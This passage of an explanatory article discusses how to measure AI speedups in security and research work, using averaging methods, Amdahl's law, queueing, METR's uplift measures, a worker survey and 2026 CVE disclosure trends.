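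Human checking is a plausible explanation with less direct support. Trials measure the time until a person submits an answer, which includes any checking they do, whereas a system's log leaves that checking out. But none of these trials timed the checking separately. Participants may also check less than they would at work. Biolo and colleagues' students trusted the AI's output with little verification, and Microsoft's analysts could paste in a summary without reading it. If participants did check less, even the modest speedups from trials leave out some human time.

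None of these trials timed analysts using a 2026 agent against colleagues without one. The small gains measured from 2023 to 2025 are therefore good evidence about the chat assistants of that period but don't reliably indicate what a team would save now. Agents that close cases or complete analyses alone probably save much more, as long as people don't have to repeat the work.

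## How do single-task speedups add up to a figure for the whole job?

A security team's week contains many tasks, and AI speeds up some of them far more than others. Anyone who wants one figure for the whole week has to combine the separate speedups, and the method can matter more than the measurements. Suppose two tasks take a person 60 minutes each. With AI, one takes 1 minute and the other takes 120 minutes, so the speedups are 60× and 0.5×. There are three common ways to combine them:

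| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the speedups | (60 + 0.5) ÷ 2 | 30× |
| Geometric mean of the speedups | √(60 × 0.5) | 5.5× |
| Ratio of total times | 120 ÷ 121 | 1× |

### What each average measures

The ratio of total times is the right figure for someone who has to do both tasks. Together, the tasks take 120 minutes by hand and 121 with AI, so the AI saves no time.

The mean of the speedups measures how much human work gets done per hour if people split their AI-assisted time equally between the two kinds of task. An hour on the first kind completes 60 tasks, worth 60 hours of human work, and an hour on the second completes half a task, worth 30 minutes. That is 60.5 hours of human work in two hours, or about 30×. Splitting time this way means doing 120 tasks of the first kind for every one of the second, which few teams need. The method also gives contradictory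 results when the comparison is reversed. The person's speedups over the AI are 1/60 and 2, with a mean of 1.01, which makes the person slightly faster than the AI even though the first calculation made the AI about 30 times as fast as the person.

The geometric mean avoids this contradiction, since reversing the comparison turns 5.5 into 1 ÷ 5.5. It counts halving a short task's time the same as halving a long task's. *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (Nematallah, 2026) recommends it for computer benchmarks where a test's length has nothing to do with its importance. It is a sensible way to rank AI systems on a set of test tasks, but it doesn't measure hours saved. A manager who applied the 5.5× to the two tasks above would expect them to take 22 minutes.

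When total time is what matters, Nematallah's method is to weight each speedup by the task's share of the original time and take the harmonic mean:

overall speedup = 1 ÷ (w₁ ÷ s₁ + w₂ ÷ s₂ + …)

Each w is a share of the human time, and each s is the speedup on that share. For the two tasks, the formula gives 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ 60 + 0.5 ÷ 0.5), or 0.99×, the same as the ratio of total times. The formula is useful when a paper reports human times and speedups but not the AI's times.

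The choice of average can also change which AI ranks first. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test in which agents try to make existing programs run faster, the model Hy4-Preview had the highest geometric mean speedup, at 2.13×. GPT-6 Astra came first on a score that ranks models in the same order as the harmonic mean. The benchmark's harmonic mean counts a wrong or slower program as 1×, because the user can keep the original. Similarly, people can avoid slowdowns by working without AI on some tasks, if they know beforehand where it will slow them down. Someone who used AI for only the first of the two 60-minute tasks would need 61 minutes for both, a speedup of about 2×.

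A maximum or a range of speedups can't show the overall speedup, because it leaves out how many tasks got each one. Take 100 tasks that each need 60 minutes by hand. If AI does 99 of them in 1 minute each and one in 120 minutes, the overall speedup is 27×. If it does one in 1 minute and 99 in 120 minutes each, the overall speedup is 0.5×. In both cases the range is 0.5× to 60× and the maximum is 60×. A maximum also tends to rise as researchers try more tasks, even if the AI stays the same.

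The choice of average also affects the human baseline. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), METR's current set has 228 tasks, typically with about four timed attempts each. METR's geometric means are about 25% lower than ordinary means, so a 4× speedup calculated from its human times would become about 5× with ordinary means. METR doesn't use the AI's running time in its estimates. A METR researcher notes that converting them into a speedup would require measuring the time people spend prompting, waiting, checking and writing code themselves.

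### Amdahl's law

Gene Amdahl, a computer architect, argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer helps only with the part of a program that can use them. The same reasoning applies to a job that AI speeds up in part. If p is the share of the original time that gets faster, and s is the speedup on that share, then:

overall speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

*Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026), an essay on AI in chip design, gives the example of a 20× speedup on a fifth of the work. The overall speedup is 1 ÷ (0.8 + 0.01), or 1.235×. If that fifth took no time at all, the overall speedup would be only 1.25×, because the other four-fifths would take as long as before.

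Assuming 40-hour weeks, Orion's three timed stages take a person 40, 80 and 1 hours, a total of 121. Orion takes 62 minutes, 49 minutes and 80 seconds, or about 1.9 hours. The combined speedup is 121 ÷ 1.9, or about 65×, before counting any human checking.

A fuzzing campaign also includes crash triage, for which Bazalii and Fleischer give no times. Assume that it takes an analyst 40 hours by hand:

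| Time for crash triage when the team uses Orion | Total by hand | Total with Orion | Speedup | Time saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out of the comparison | 121 hours | 1.9 hours | 65× | 98% |
| 40 hours (no help from AI) | 161 hours | 41.9 hours | 3.8× | 74% |
| 20 hours | 161 hours | 21.9 hours | 7.4× | 86% |
| 4 hours | 161 hours | 5.9 hours | 27× | 96% |

The 3.8× figure is probably too low, since Orion has an agent for crash triage. But the overall speedup depends heavily on triage time, which nobody measured. If triage stays at 40 hours, a version of Orion that ran ten times as fast would raise the speedup only from 3.8× to 4.0×. Halving the triage time instead would raise it to 7.4×.

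The first two rows save the same 119 hours. Under Amdahl's law, the saving on the fast stages remains, but the overall speedup depends on how much other work the job includes. Hours saved are therefore a safer figure than a speedup to apply from one team to another.

The formula assumes that the stages follow one another. That is always true of one person's working time, but stages can overlap in elapsed time. Suppose a fuzzing run on one library takes 24 hours, and during that time an analyst spends 8 hours writing harnesses for the next. If AI cuts the writing to 1 hour, the analyst saves 7 hours, but the two tasks together still take 24 hours. Elapsed time falls only when a step on the critical path gets faster. The critical path is the longest chain of steps in which each must wait for the one before.

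### Queues for human attention

Amdahl's law also treats the time for the slow stages as fixed. In practice, a faster stage can lengthen the wait at the next one by sending it more work. Suppose one reviewer works 40 hours a week and takes an average of 4 hours per report. Reports arrive at random, and review times vary widely. At 5 reports a week, the reviewer is busy half the time, and the average report waits 4 working hours for review to start. At 9 reports a week, the average wait is 36 hours. At 10 or more, the queue keeps growing. A finder who uses AI to send 1.8 times as many reports could make the average wait nine times as long.

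*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses the same branch of mathematics to show that AI can lengthen waits even when the number of tasks stays the same and the average task gets shorter. This can happen when a few tasks need lengthy rework. Suppose a new task arrives every 8 working hours on average and always takes a person 4 hours by hand. With AI, a person reviews the result in an hour, but in one case out of ten the reviewer misses an error that later takes 20 hours to fix.

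| | By hand | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average human time per task | 4 hours | 3 hours |
| Average wait before someone starts | 2 hours | 4.5 hours |
| Average time from arrival to completion | 6 hours | 7.5 hours |

For the whole job, the speedup is 1.3× in working time but 0.8× in elapsed time, which means the job takes longer to finish. An occasional 21-hour task delays everything after it, and the shorter tasks don't make up for the delay.

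An overloaded team gets the opposite result. If a task arrives every 4.2 hours, people working by hand are busy 95% of the time, and the average wait is 40 hours. AI cuts that wait to 19 hours, because freeing a little capacity shortens waits a lot when a team has almost none to spare. Bartolucci and Vivo's model is a calculation rather than a measurement, and it treats a team as a single reviewer. But it gives a good reason to record the longest cases as well as the average, since two AI systems with the same average can produce very different queues.

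### When AI changes which tasks people do

So far, the work has been the same with and without AI. People who get a faster tool usually change what they do with their time, and then there are two possible weeks to time. In May 2026, METR distinguished three measures of uplift, its term for the productivity gain from AI:

- Uplift on old tasks is the speedup on the tasks people did before they had AI.
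- Uplift on new tasks is the speedup on the tasks people choose once they have AI.
- Uplift in value compares how much the work is worth, not how long it takes.

Suppose an analyst used to spend a 40-hour week on two harnesses at 10 hours each and four crash triages at 5 hours each. AI cuts a harness to 1 hour and doesn't affect triage. The analyst now writes ten harnesses a week and triages six crashes:

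| | Time by hand | Time with AI | Number in the old week | Number in the new week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | 10 hours | 1 hour | 2 | 10 |
| Crash triage | 5 hours | 5 hours | 4 | 6 |
| Whole week by hand | | | 40 hours | 130 hours |
| Whole week with AI | | | 22 hours | 40 hours |
| Speedup | | | 1.8× | 3.25× |

A company could truthfully report 10× for harnesses, 3.25× for the analyst's current work or 1.8× for the work the analyst used to do.

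#### Where the value lies

Under certain conditions, the uplift in value lies between the other two, here between 1.8× and 3.25×. In 40 hours with AI, the analyst could do the old mix 1.8 times over, completing 3.6 harnesses and 7.3 triages. An analyst who instead chooses ten harnesses and six triages must value that mix at least as much, so the uplift in value is at least 1.8×.

The upper limit comes from what the analyst could have done without AI. In 40 hours, that was about 31% of the new mix, or roughly three harnesses and two triages. The analyst chose to do two harnesses and four triages instead, so the old week was worth at least 31% as much as the new one. The new week is therefore worth at most 3.25 times as much as the old one (1 ÷ 0.308). Economists have used the same reasoning since the 1920s to measure the cost of living when people buy different things as prices change.

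*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) sets out the two conditions. People must divide their time in the way that produces the most value, and doing twice as much of everything must be worth exactly twice as much. The second condition is doubtful for fuzzing. A sensible analyst tests the riskiest functions first, so the tenth harness for a library is probably worth less than the second. In that case, even the 1.8× could overstate the gain in value.

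The first condition fails when people misjudge what AI does for them, as the developers in METR's early trial did. Suppose AI lengthened triage from 5 hours to 6, but the analyst believed it was a great help and spent the whole week on triage. The uplift on the new tasks would be 5 ÷ 6, or 0.8×, while the uplift on the old mix would be 40 ÷ 26, or 1.5×. METR also notes that people may choose tasks to learn a new tool rather than to get the most done that week, which could also reverse the usual order.

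If the conditions hold, the shift in the analyst's time can narrow the range. Harnesses took half of the old week and a quarter of the new one, even though there were five times as many. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, shows how to use such a shift to estimate the elasticity of substitution, written ε. This number describes how readily people replace one kind of task with another when the time costs change. At zero, they keep the two in fixed proportions. At 1, they keep spending the same share of their time on each. The analyst's shift implies an ε of about 0.52. If s is the old time share of the faster task and β is its speedup, then:

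uplift in value = ((1 − s) + s × β^(ε − 1))^(1 ÷ (ε − 1))

With s = 0.5 and β = 10, the result is 2.3×. The formula assumes that ε stays the same however little time harnesses take. Cunningham warns that this assumption is risky when the saving is large. Even so, a team can get the inputs from two timesheets and a measured speedup, and 2.3× is more informative than a choice between 1.8× and 10×.

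#### Why large speedups widen the range

METR works through two examples in which an engineer splits the day equally between documents and code, before and after getting AI. When code gets 2 times as fast, the old-task and new-task figures are close together. When it gets 5 times as fast, they are much further apart. The last row of this table extends the calculation to 100×, closer to the speedups that papers report for security tasks:

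| Speedup on code | Uplift on old tasks | Uplift in value | Uplift on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.3× | 1.4× | 1.5× |
| 5× | 1.7× | 2.2× | 3× |
| 100× | 2× | 10× | 50× |

The choice of which week to time makes little difference at a 2× speedup, but at 100× the two time ratios differ by a factor of 25, and neither is a good guide to the value of the work.

The worst case is what METR calls a Cadillac task, one that people do only because AI has made it quick. In Cunningham's example from his own work, five minutes a day of literature reviews with ChatGPT might replace 8 hours of reading by hand, a speedup of about 100×. Counting those 8 hours would credit him with 16 hours of work in an 8-hour day, but his output has not doubled, because he would never have spent 8 hours a day on those reviews. Cunningham and Whitfill show that, for tasks like this, the new-task figure can overstate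 the gain in value by any amount.

A researcher can keep people from changing their tasks by assigning everyone the same one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people used either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and had eight hours of working time to make the same script run faster. But this design measures the gain from a newer model on one task, and we can't infer much from that about how a whole week's work would change.

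### What technical workers report

METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked separately about AI's effect on the speed and value of their work. More than a third were academics or PhD students, a quarter were software engineers, and most of the rest were researchers, founders or managers. The median answer for speed was 3×. METR asked about value in three differently worded questions, and the medians ranged from 1.4× to 2×.

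The theory predicts a gap in this direction. People who answer the speed question probably think of the tasks they do now, including some they would have skipped without AI. METR had expected a larger gap, because it knew of academics building small websites that might have taken 30 times as long by hand. If someone spends a tenth of the week on such a website and gets no speedup on anything else, the speedup for the week is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30, or 3.9×, but the week is far less than 3.9 times as valuable.

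All these figures are respondents' estimates rather than measurements. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those with strong views on AI may have been more willing to answer. METR's staff, who know how badly participants in its early 2025 trial overestimated their speed, reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey. METR also looked closely at seven people who reported gains of 10× or more on at least two of the value questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

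Respondents' answers about value were also inconsistent. They estimated both how long equally valuable work would have taken without AI and what fraction of the value would remain without it. Someone who answered "twice as long" to the first question should have answered "half" to the second, but the two answers often didn't match. The survey is reasonable evidence that people notice a difference between working faster and achieving more, but weak evidence for the size of either, especially in security work, which it did not examine separately.

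### Work that nobody would have done by hand

The argument about Cadillac tasks can go too far. Bazalii and Fleischer present Orion partly as a way to run fuzzing campaigns in "settings where human effort alone was impractical". Such a campaign saves no human time, because people would not have run it on their own, but it still finds real bugs.

Suppose a team uses AI to write harnesses for 300 functions in 300 hours. Writing them by hand would have taken 3,000 hours, which the team would never have agreed to spend. The 10× speedup implies a saving of 2,700 hours, which therefore overstates the gain. Counting no gain would also be wrong. The team thought the harnesses were worth 300 hours but not 3,000, so it gained somewhere between zero and 2,700 hours, and a time ratio can't narrow that range.

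Cunningham and Whitfill treat a lack of earlier effort on a task as evidence that the task had little value relative to the work it required. This is convincing for a personal app, where the person who saves the time also gets the benefit, but less so for open-source security. A volunteer who never wrote 300 harnesses may have lacked the time, and fixing a serious bug mostly benefits millions of users who had no part in the decision.

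For this kind of work, it is better to count results. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, propose measuring accepted improvements per maintainer-hour. They expect AI to make candidate bugs easy to produce while validation, patch review and release work remain scarce. Unconfirmed findings don't count toward this measure, and it works even when nobody knows how long the job would have taken by hand. It leaves out the finder's hours, so a company that pays for both finding and fixing should add them. It also needs to account for severity, or ten trivial fixes will score higher than one important one.

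### Disclosures and fixes in 2026

If AI had sped up all security work, public records of vulnerabilities might show it. Lbath and colleagues examined the CVE list, a public catalogue that gives each disclosed vulnerability its own number. Organizations published 39,638 records from January to October 2025 and 89,749 in the same months of 2026, 2.3 times as many. Over the same period, the time vendors took to fix a reported vulnerability did not change noticeably. In a sample of 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a program that passes researchers' findings to vendors, the yearly median stayed between 96 and 119 days from 2016 to 2026.

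Disclosures grew by a factor of 2.3, but this doesn't measure a speedup because the records don't include how many hours people worked. More people were also looking. Among records that name a finder, the number of different finders grew by a factor of 2.6 and the number of records by 2.1, so the average finder was credited with about a fifth fewer records. AI may still be responsible for much of the growth. First-time finders received 70% of the credits in 2026, up from 51% in 2025, and some of them probably could not have found a vulnerability without AI. A speedup can't be calculated for those people, because there is no time without AI to compare against.

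It is also unclear how much of the increase is due to AI. Only 2,290 of the 2026 records (about 2.6%) name an AI system as the finder, up from 268 in 2025. The 2026 count is a lower limit because most records don't mention any tool. Six large issuers, including GitHub, Microsoft and the Linux kernel project, account for two-thirds of the growth, so changes in how a few organizations search for and record bugs could have a large effect.

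The steady time to fix is equally weak evidence that AI has not made patching faster. Most of those 100 or so days are probably spent on waiting, testing and release schedules. If writing the patch takes 2 days out of 100, writing it 10× faster shortens the total to 98.2 days, too small a change to notice in a yearly median. The Zero Day Initiative also gives vendors 120 days before it publishes, and a vendor that finishes early may still wait for its next planned release.

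A constant delay can hide a real gain. A vendor that fixes twice as many bugs with the same staff, while still taking 100 days for each, has doubled its output per working hour without changing its elapsed time. Lbath and colleagues consider it possible that defenders have handled more findings at the same pace, but they can't confirm this from their sample because none of its advisories credit an AI system. The median also covers only bugs that vendors fixed. If a growing number of reports never get a fix, the median can stay level while the backlog gets longer.

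The records suggest that the owners of code have benefited most from AI so far, as Lbath and colleagues conclude. Vendors and projects published 2.8 times as many records about their own software as in 2025, while outside organizations such as researchers and bug bounty programs published 1.6 times as many. This difference fits the reasoning behind Amdahl's law, since an owner who finds a bug can start fixing it immediately, whereas an outsider's report has to wait for someone else to look at it.

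Google's Chrome browser is the only case in their data where fixes for AI findings can be timed separately. In 2026, Chrome's developers fixed externally reported bugs in a median of 36 to 45 days. When the report named an AI system as the finder, the median was 16 to 26 days. AI reports may contain better evidence, which would save the developers time. They may also describe more serious bugs, which the developers would have fixed first whoever had found them.
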